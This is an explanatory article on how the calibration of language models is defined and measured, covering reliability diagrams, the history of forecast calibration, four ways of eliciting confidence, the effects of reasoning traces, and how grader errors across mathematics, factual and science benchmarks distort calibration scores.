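# Measuring the Calibration of Language Models Across Mathematics, Factual, Science and Reasoning Benchmarks

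## What it means for a model to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. The term comes from the study of weather forecasts and human judgement, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on for every level of confidence. Researchers usually check this on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

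### The definition

Confidence here means a number p from 0 to 1 that the model offers as the probability that its answer is correct. Accuracy means the share of answers that are in fact correct. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given", so the condition is that, among all answers with confidence p, the share that is correct equals p. This must hold at every level of confidence the model uses. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes the condition in this form and illustrates it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 are expected to be correct.

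The formula does not apply to a single answer. A wrong answer at confidence 0.7 is not evidence of miscalibration, since three in ten such answers should be wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 are true. That judge is plainly miscalibrated, but we can tell only because there are many statements. Asking for the "true" probability of one answer doesn't help either. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) argues that nobody has a workable way to determine the real chance of rain on a particular day, and that calibration is attractive because it needs only forecasts and outcomes.

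A test with a finite number of answers can only estimate a model's calibration, because accuracy varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 10 independent answers at confidence 0.8 will get exactly 8 right only about 30% of the time. With 100 such answers, its accuracy will usually fall between 0.72 and 0.88.

A calibration estimate also applies only to the population of questions it was measured on. The same model may be calibrated on trivia but badly overconfident on algebra, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

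### Two inputs, four kinds of question

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that every calibration metric uses, for each answer, a confidence and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. The confidence may come from the model's words, from the probabilities it computes while writing, or from how often repeated attempts agree. The judgement comes from a grader, which may be a matching rule, a program or another model.

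Errors in either input affect the score. For example, some of the official answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares results on the original exam with results on a corrected version. On the corrected version, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error (a summary of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect) fell from 56 to 49, so errors in the exam caused some of the model's apparent overconfidence.

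Both inputs are easier to get for some questions than for others. Most benchmarks in use fall into four domains, and a made-up or borrowed question illustrates each.

| Domain | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? | 400 |
| Facts | What is absinthe? | A liqueur |
| Science | An isotope has a half-life of 6 hours. What fraction of a sample is left after 24 hours? (A) 1/4 (B) 1/8 (C) 1/16 (D) 1/24 | (C) |
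| General reasoning | Four people sit in a row. Ann is to the left of Ben, Cara is to the right of Ben, and Dan is somewhere between Ann and Ben. Who is second from the left? | Dan |

The absinthe question is from Lichtenstein and colleagues, who use it to show that the form of a question limits how confident someone can reasonably be. Confidence in an answer to the open-ended version can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the question is "a precious stone or a liqueur?", confidence in the chosen option should be at least 0.5, because anyone who thinks an option is less likely than that should pick the other one. With k options the minimum is 1/k, which is 0.25 for the isotope question.

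Some researchers test each domain separately. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 mathematics questions from the website Mathematics Stack Exchange, 400 logic puzzles and separate sets for factual recall.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions using only three levels of confidence. It gets 40 of 50 answers right at 0.95 confidence, 21 of 30 at 0.75, and 11 of 20 at 0.55.

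| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Position on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | on the diagonal |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 below it |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 below it |
| All answers | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | (mean confidence 0.81) |

The standard way to plot such data is a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration curve. It shows confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. The model is overconfident at points below the diagonal and underconfident at points above it. This model has three points. The leftmost is on the diagonal, the middle one is slightly below it, and the rightmost is well below it. The model's stated confidence is therefore reliable when it is unsure but much too high when it is nearly certain.

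Models often give many different confidence values, so an analyst groups the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.60 to 0.69, and plots each bin's mean confidence against its accuracy. The choice of bin boundaries can change the plot.

A reliability diagram does not show how many answers lie behind each point, as Guo and colleagues note. Here the worst-calibrated point represents half of all the answers and the best-calibrated point a fifth, which a reader could not tell from the three dots. The table lists these counts, and many papers include a histogram next to the diagram to show how the answers are distributed.

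The counts also help distinguish miscalibration from chance. If the model's 0.75 were accurate, it would still get 21 or fewer out of 30 right about one time in three, so the middle point is weak evidence of miscalibration. If its 0.95 were accurate, it would get 40 or fewer out of 50 right only about once in 6,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall at the top of the scale. Both figures assume that the answers are independent.

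Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers. The mean confidence here is (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.72, so the overconfidence is 0.09. A negative value means the model is underconfident.

An overconfidence of zero is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and half with a confidence of 0.5, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.70, so its overconfidence is zero, even though its confidence is 0.2 too high in the first half and 0.2 too low in the second.

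### Calibration and accuracy

A model can be calibrated even if it has little knowledge. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. The model in the table would also be calibrated if it gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72. Its single point would fall on the diagonal, but its accuracy would not improve, and users would lose their only indication of which answers to check.

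*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst error possible. So a calibration score doesn't measure accuracy, and it is a poor measure of how often a model makes things up.

Accuracy isn't a substitute for measuring calibration either. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier of a 1990s design with a modern 110-layer one on the same pictures. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while the old network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Language models can also differ in calibration when their accuracy is similar. In August 2025, two models on the public leaderboard for the exam mentioned above, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last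 Exam* (2025), had accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% but calibration errors of 72 and 34. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Where the idea comes from

Meteorologists were the first to study calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions to which he had attached weights. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the predictions he rated "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time and those he rated "doubtful" 78.7%. Cooke's weights were labels rather than probabilities, so they could not be too high or too low. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for probability forecasts that was meant to give forecasters no reason to misstate their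 estimates. It also compared the stated chance of rain with the observed frequency for 85 forecasts. In 1973 Allan Murphy split Brier's score into parts, one of which measures calibration. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities.

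Psychologists who ran similar tests on other people found worse calibration. In a 1962 experiment, psychology undergraduates looked at personality-test profiles and judged whether each came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. They were right 70% of the time, but their mean confidence was 78%. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed this literature and found overconfidence in most tasks. They thought the forecasters might have done better because of their years of daily practice with probabilities, but regarded that as unproven.

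Dawid considered a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated and no sensible one would be so sure of it. The theorem also gives a good reason for someone other than the forecaster to check the forecasts against the outcomes.

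Guo and colleagues drew the attention of people who build neural networks to calibration by finding that accurate modern networks tend to be overconfident. Language models looked better at first. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models and found the largest well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. They mostly studied models before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, that training tends to damage calibration. The eleven popular models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) were overconfident on average, as people are, but the size and even the direction of the error depended on how hard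 the questions were.

### Who uses the scores

Benchmark organisers use calibration measures to catch failures that accuracy scores don't show. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports calibration error because the models tested gave wrong answers with high confidence instead of expressing uncertainty. Scale AI lists calibration error beside each model's accuracy but ranks models by accuracy alone. Model developers have shown less interest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, but OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include calibration, so the practice seems to have lapsed.

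Calibration matters most to people who use a model's confidence to make decisions, such as whether a doctor should review a diagnosis, whether a software agent should act or stop and ask, or whether a machine-written example is good enough to train the next model on. Suppose a company releases the answers at 0.95 confidence in the table without review and has its staff check the rest. The company expects one in 20 of the released answers to be wrong, but one in five will be.

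## Where the confidence number comes from

A language model's answer doesn't come with a confidence number, so an evaluator has to ask the model for one or work one out. There are four common ways to do this.

| Source | Procedure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct | Text only |
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave to the text of its answer | Token probabilities |
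| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True" | Token probabilities |
| Answer consistency | Ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree | Text only, but many responses |

Different sources of confidence can give very different numbers for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't help them if the confidence expressed in the text is wrong. They want every evaluation to state which source it tests.

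### Verbalized confidence

Dai and Wang (2026) used a typical prompt in *Beyond 0–100*. They told the model to answer a question and then give its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). This method works with any model that follows instructions and adds only a few words to the output.

Models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its confidence reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

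The scale a model uses to report its confidence also affects the result. Dai and Wang tried several scales and converted each report c on a scale from l to u into a confidence of (c − l) / (u − l). Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. The gain was small for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means no loss of information) and larger for Llama 4 Maverick (from 0.82 to 0.89). Better discrimination doesn't guarantee that the confidence numbers match accuracy more closely.

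Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 gave worse results, because the models kept reporting numbers near the top. A model that writes 90 on both scales is assigned a confidence of 0.9 on a 0–100 scale but only 0.75 on a 60–100 scale. The models also kept favoring round numbers when the range was unusual. On a 0–73 scale, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five, although only a fifth of the whole numbers in that range are. On a 3–38 scale, 21.2% of one model's reports fell clearly outside the range. A stated "95" therefore partly reflects a habit of writing certain numbers, and results from different scales aren't interchangeable.

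### Token probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and twenty give 0.12. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. This makes long and short answers comparable, but the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities rather than the probability of the whole answer, so there is no particular reason for 90% of answers that score 0.9 to be correct.

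A second problem is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is divided among these answers, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in Paris.

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems if the model answers with a single letter. Suppose that on the isotope question a model gives (C) a probability of 0.60, the other three letters 0.20 between them, and all other tokens 0.20. Evaluators usually divide by the total for the four letters, which gives (C) a confidence of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Without this division, the score would mostly measure whether a model had understood the format. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration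 Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that, with their prompt, the four letters received 99% of the probability on average from instruction-tuned models (those trained further to act as assistants) but only 24% from base models, which have had no such training.

Token probabilities can be hard to get because some services don't reveal them, and software often returns them only for the most likely tokens. Müller and colleagues had to drop one base model because none of the four answer letters appeared among its 20 most likely tokens.

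### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues proposed asking the model to grade its own answers. The evaluator shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels. If "true" gets 0.72 and "false" gets 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Because the model is asked whether the answer is true, the confidence doesn't depend on how many other ways the answer could have been worded.

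The method still depends on token probabilities, so it fails when they do. It also has the model evaluate its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models assign significantly higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer from a user.

### Answer consistency

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. To measure consistency, an evaluator collects, say, ten responses, extracts the final answer from each, and groups answers that mean the same thing. If seven of the ten answers are 400, the confidence in 400 is 0.7.

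Some researchers score only the most common answer, which gives one number per question. Müller and colleagues score every response by how many others agree with it, so the three dissenting responses get low scores of their own.

Müller and colleagues list three ways the method can fail. A model may make the same mistake every time and so appear certain of it. An ambiguous question may produce several reasonable answers. The method may also group answers incorrectly, which is a small risk with numbers and a larger one with free text. Generating ten responses also takes ten times as much compute as generating one.

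Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why agreement between samples should be calibrated. Training adjusts a base model's probabilities to predict text better. If the model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. But this correction is possible only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason first or have had further training. The paper's experiments on four datasets matched these predictions.

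### Why a reasoning trace spoils token probability

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model working on the seating puzzle writes a trace that ends "so Ben is second from the left", which is wrong. It will then give "Ben" as its final answer with a probability close to 1, because the answer only repeats the line above it. That number is P(answer | question, trace), while the useful quantity is P(answer | question). The two are related by

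P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace),

where the sum runs over all the traces the model could have written. If 60% of its traces conclude "Dan" and 40% conclude "Ben", the final token has a probability near 1 every time, but the probability of "Dan" given the question alone is about 0.6. Answer consistency estimates this 0.6, because every new response comes with a new trace.

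In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. On visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but its token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking score for token probabilities fell from 0.43 to 0.22, while the score for answer consistency rose from 0.35 to 0.68.

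The researchers then took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which the trace mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model scored without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that naming the answer in the trace causes much of the drop, at least for that kind of question. Reasoning also hurt answer consistency, whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when the task was to identify pet breeds.

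Text-only models also reach their answers early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer through the reasoning trace and finds that it tends to jump at a single sentence. One Gemma 4 model often reached its answer after 13–23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves the final-answer tokens out of its confidence score because confidence in them can be high even when the reasoning is poor.

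Measuring confidence over the trace itself also has problems. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) finds that average token confidence is higher in correct traces, but warns that a few very confident tokens can hide many uncertain passages. A popular alternative is to use the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with a small model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it mostly measured trace length. Ranking traces by length alone worked at least as well.

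### The methods on the same responses

Müller and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods, in two experiments. The first examined the probabilities that up to 20 models gave to option letters on four multiple-choice datasets, from general exam questions to graduate-level science. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct.

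The researchers call this collapse "polarization" and distinguish it from overconfidence. A model is overconfident if it gives 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time and 0.7 to answers that are right 50% of the time, and subtracting 0.2 from each score corrects this. If a model gives 0.99 to every answer, no adjustment to the scores can show which answers are doubtful.

The calibration of reasoning models varied by developer. The gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early, and their probabilities also collapsed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their traces, and their calibration was largely as good as that of base models or better, so a reasoning trace doesn't always make token probabilities unreliable. Müller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because they were trained differently, but the developers don't disclose enough for them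 to check.

The second experiment covered 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets (eight, counting the easy and hard parts of one separately). The researchers took 250 questions from each and collected ten responses to every prompt. For multiple-choice questions, they used a separate prompt for each of the four options, asking whether that option was correct. This came to 57,500 responses per model and 685,000 in total, after they halved the number for one expensive combination of model and dataset. They applied all four methods to the same stored responses, so differences between the methods can't be due to differences in the answers.

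Three of the four methods failed:

- **Verbalized confidence** clustered on a few high values and showed no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. It did somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on hard science questions.
- **P(True)** was near 1 for many models regardless of whether the answer was right, as one would expect after the collapse of token probabilities.
- **Claim-conditioned probability**, which took the place of plain token probability here, was near 0 for long responses. It uses a second model to check whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning, then multiplies the resulting confidences together. Even at 0.99 per token, a response of 286 tokens, the average on the dataset with the shortest responses, would score only 0.06.

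Answer consistency was the confidence measure that worked. Responses that agreed with more of the other responses were more often correct, and the reliability diagrams were close to the diagonal across models and datasets.

Two features of the design limit what this result means. The main chart compares the methods by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. That correlation would be perfect even for a model that was overconfident by 0.2 at every level, so the evidence for calibration comes from the diagrams. On multiple-choice questions, the method scores yes-or-no judgements about single options. Three in four options are wrong, so a model that always answered "no" would be perfectly consistent and right 75% of the time.

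The result also conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning both break this kind of calibration. Müller and colleagues present their work as extending the earlier finding, but all 12 of their models were instruction-tuned and reasoned step by step. The results may differ because Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common answer to each question. For now, answer consistency looks like the most informative of the four methods for models that reason, but its calibration needs checking on each new model and dataset.

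### This response, or this question?

Confidence can mean the chance that a particular response is correct or the chance that the model would solve the question if asked again. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call agreement with the first chance "response calibration" and agreement with the second "capability calibration".

Let s be the confidence, let C be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if not, and let μ be the share of the model's responses to the question that are correct. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and its target, uses (s − C)² for the first target and (s − μ)² for the second. Yang and colleagues prove that, averaged over the model's possible responses to a question,

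E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

Because C is always 0 or 1, C² = C, and the left side expands to s² − 2sμ + μ. The term (s − μ)² expands to s² − 2sμ + μ². The difference is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of C. For a whole dataset, the two losses differ by the average of this variance.

If a model solves a question 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0 on the capability target. On the response target, its error is 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24, the lowest that any single confidence number can achieve. A confidence of 0.9 has errors of 0.09 and 0.33, which also differ by 0.24.

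The theorem assumes that s is the same for every response to the question. A perfect checker that gave 1 to correct responses and 0 to wrong ones would score 0 on the response target but 0.24 on the capability target, because its confidence is never close to 0.6. The ideal confidence for either target is therefore penalised on the other.

Answer consistency can be far from the capability target. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of ten, its consistency is 0.8 but it solves the question at most 20% of the time. This kind of error may have affected one result from Yang and colleagues, who estimated μ from 100 responses per question. On graduate-level science questions, the consistency of the model Olmo 3 7B over ten samples had a Brier score of 0.225, slightly worse than the 0.213 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1.

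They also adapted verbalized confidence to this target by showing the model only the question and asking how likely it was to answer correctly. The results depended heavily on the model. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.12 on trivia, against 0.26 for random numbers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.47 on a set of hard factual questions, against 0.31 for random numbers, and answered only 3% of those questions correctly.

### Predicting success over several attempts

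The choice of target matters most when a model gets several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance μ of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, which is 0.97 for μ = 0.6 and four attempts. Someone who saw only one response and used its correctness as μ would predict either 1 or 0. They would predict 0 40% of the time, when the actual chance is 0.97.

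Yang and colleagues measured this error using the true value of each target. They compared both with a probe, a simple model trained to predict μ from the language model's internal activations. These are the mean squared errors for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on the harder AIME competition.

| Benchmark | Confidence used | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
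| MATH-500 | True capability | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | One response's correctness | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| MATH-500 | Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| AIME | True capability | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| AIME | One response's correctness | 0.052 | 0.099 | 0.231 | 0.417 |
| AIME | Probe | 0.058 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.299 |

The near-zero errors for true capability follow from the formula. The probe's results are more informative because a real system could use a probe. On MATH-500, the probe beat perfect knowledge of one response. On AIME, it did so only at 64 attempts, and its errors were large throughout.

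Capability is the right target for decisions made before the model answers, such as whether to send a question to a stronger model or how many attempts to allow. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, attempt number k + 1 adds μ(1 − μ)^k to the chance of success, where μ is the chance that a single attempt is correct. For a question with μ = 0.6, the first three attempts add 0.60, 0.24 and 0.096. After two attempts, it is better to use the next one on a new question with μ = 0.1, because that adds 0.1 rather than 0.096.

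Response correctness is the right target once there is an answer to accept or reject. A company that releases answers at 0.95 confidence without review needs to know whether each answer is right. The model's 60% success rate on such questions is useful background, but it doesn't distinguish a correct response from a wrong one to the same question.

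## What counts as a correct answer in each domain

Graders follow different rules in different domains, because the answers take different forms.

### Mathematics

A model might answer the counting question with 400, 400.0 or "400 numbers", and a grader has to recognise all three. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A program extracts the final answer from the text after the reasoning, parses it into a standard form and compares it with the official answer character by character. If the two differ, the program tests whether they are mathematically equal.

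*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares answers as numbers for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so 64 and 64.00 match. For the competition problems in MATH, it mostly compares answers as tidied-up text, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers. It marks a response wrong if the final answer isn't in the required box, but leaves out questions whose official solution has no boxed answer.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used graders on 4,990 official answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The two lowest figures came from two settings of the same software library, and most of those failures involved spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another grader tolerated a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. Models don't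 produce all these variants equally often, so the figures don't measure the graders' error rates on real responses.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders on real responses to four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, after checking 1,000 of them against human judgements. Over 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but the graders rejected 14% of correct answers on average. These false rejections were more common for stronger models and harder datasets. On general science questions, where answers include units and words, one grader accepted only 47% of correct answers.

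### Short facts and exam questions

Graders for short factual questions often use a list of aliases, or accepted names for the same answer. If the list for the absinthe question contains "liqueur" and "spirit", an exact match fails on "It's a green liqueur flavoured with wormwood". A model grader can assess the whole sentence and can also flag a response that gives no final answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested graders on 330 constructed cases with the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "no choice". All seven model graders got at least 96.7% right, while a rule-based program that could not output "no choice" got 63.3%.

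Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, though a model may write out an option's text instead of its letter. *General-Reasoner* (2025) gives this as one reason rule-based graders reject correct answers. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a rule-based grader accepted 22.2% and a model trained for grading accepted 78.7%. The difference was especially large in physics and engineering and smaller in economics, where more questions are multiple choice.

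Some studies ask the model to give a probability for every option, so options can tie for the highest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* takes the option with the highest probability as the answer and splits the credit when options tie. A model that puts 0.5 on each of two options therefore earns half a point if one of them is right.

### Proofs and long text

A proof has no final answer to look up. One shortcut is to grade only its conclusion, as the grading prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does, but then a proof with an invalid step can pass. Grading each step of the argument is hard to do reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of graded reasoning steps, are wrong.

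A computer can check that a proof written in a formal language such as Lean establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that found statements too empty to test anything, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which lower them. Phan and colleagues avoided these difficulties by excluding proof questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*.

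Step-by-step grading also allows partial credit, but the definition of calibration requires each answer to be either correct or incorrect. Suppose every proof a model writes earns 5 marks out of 7 and the model always gives a confidence of 0.7. If the evaluator uses the average fraction of marks earned, 0.71, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. If only complete proofs count as correct, its accuracy is 0 and its overconfidence is 0.7. The evaluator should therefore tell the model which rule applies before asking for its confidence.

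Long answers contain many claims, and graders usually check them one at a time. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a human reviewer audited 946 groups of answers from web-search tasks, using the cited pages to label each group correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Two reviewers agreed on 160 of the 172 groups that both labelled. An evaluator has to decide whether unverifiable claims count as wrong or are excluded, and whether the confidence applies to each claim or to the whole text. If ten independent claims each have a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 35%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard both confidence and correctness as still undefined for open-ended writing.

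### Refusals, unreadable output and questions without answers

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions at 0.8 confidence, gets 64 right and declines the other 20, its expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator treats the refusals. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
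|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wrong, with confidence 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Wrong, with confidence 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The seemingly perverse result in the last row can occur on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues instruct their model grader to record "None" if a response has no final answer, to mark anything ambiguous as wrong, and to enter a confidence of 100 if the response doesn't state one. The grader then scores a model that says only "I don't know" as if it had been certain of a wrong answer.

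Leaving cases out can also distort measured accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* started with 230 logic questions from a law school admission test and had 86 after cleaning, while a set of 1,000 science questions lost only five. If a model got 50 of those 86 right, its accuracy would be 58%, but its accuracy on all 230 could be anywhere from 22% to 84%. The missing questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since a model has more chances to break the required format on long and difficult problems.

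Sometimes the grader fails to produce a result. One of the graders Xin tested crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers and accepted all the rest. Its accuracy on these correct answers is 100% if the evaluator drops the failures, but 87.3% if the evaluator counts them as rejections.

Questions with no valid answer need a different rule, because the right response is to say what is wrong with the question. A grader that treats such a response as a refusal will penalise the best responses. *MIRROR* (2026), a calibration benchmark, includes 110 questions with a false premise and 110 with a sound one. The labels from a human check of all 220 differed from the automatic labels on 35, in every case because of a parsing error.

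### How grader error becomes apparent miscalibration

Take a group of answers with confidence p from a perfectly calibrated model, so that a share p of them is correct. If the grader rejects a share r of the correct answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

If a calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and the grader rejects 10% of the correct ones, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The model then appears to have an ECE of 0.09, all of it due to the grader. The table gives the measured accuracy of a calibrated model for three graders.

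| Confidence and true accuracy | Rejects 10% of correct answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A strict grader lowers measured accuracy most at high confidence, where there are more correct answers to reject, and a lenient grader raises it most at low confidence, where there are more wrong answers to accept. A lenient grader can also hide overconfidence. If a model is right on 80% of its answers at 0.9 confidence and the grader accepts half of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 90%, which matches the model's confidence.

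If a rule-based grader rejected correct answers at the average rates from Huang and colleagues, a calibrated model at 0.9 confidence would appear to be 77% accurate in mathematics and 42% accurate in general science. An evaluator who used that grader for both would wrongly conclude that the model was far more overconfident about science than about mathematics.

Replacing the rules with a model grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 competition problems in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With that model grader, a calibrated model's answers would appear 79% accurate at 0.9 confidence and 59% accurate at 0.5 confidence.

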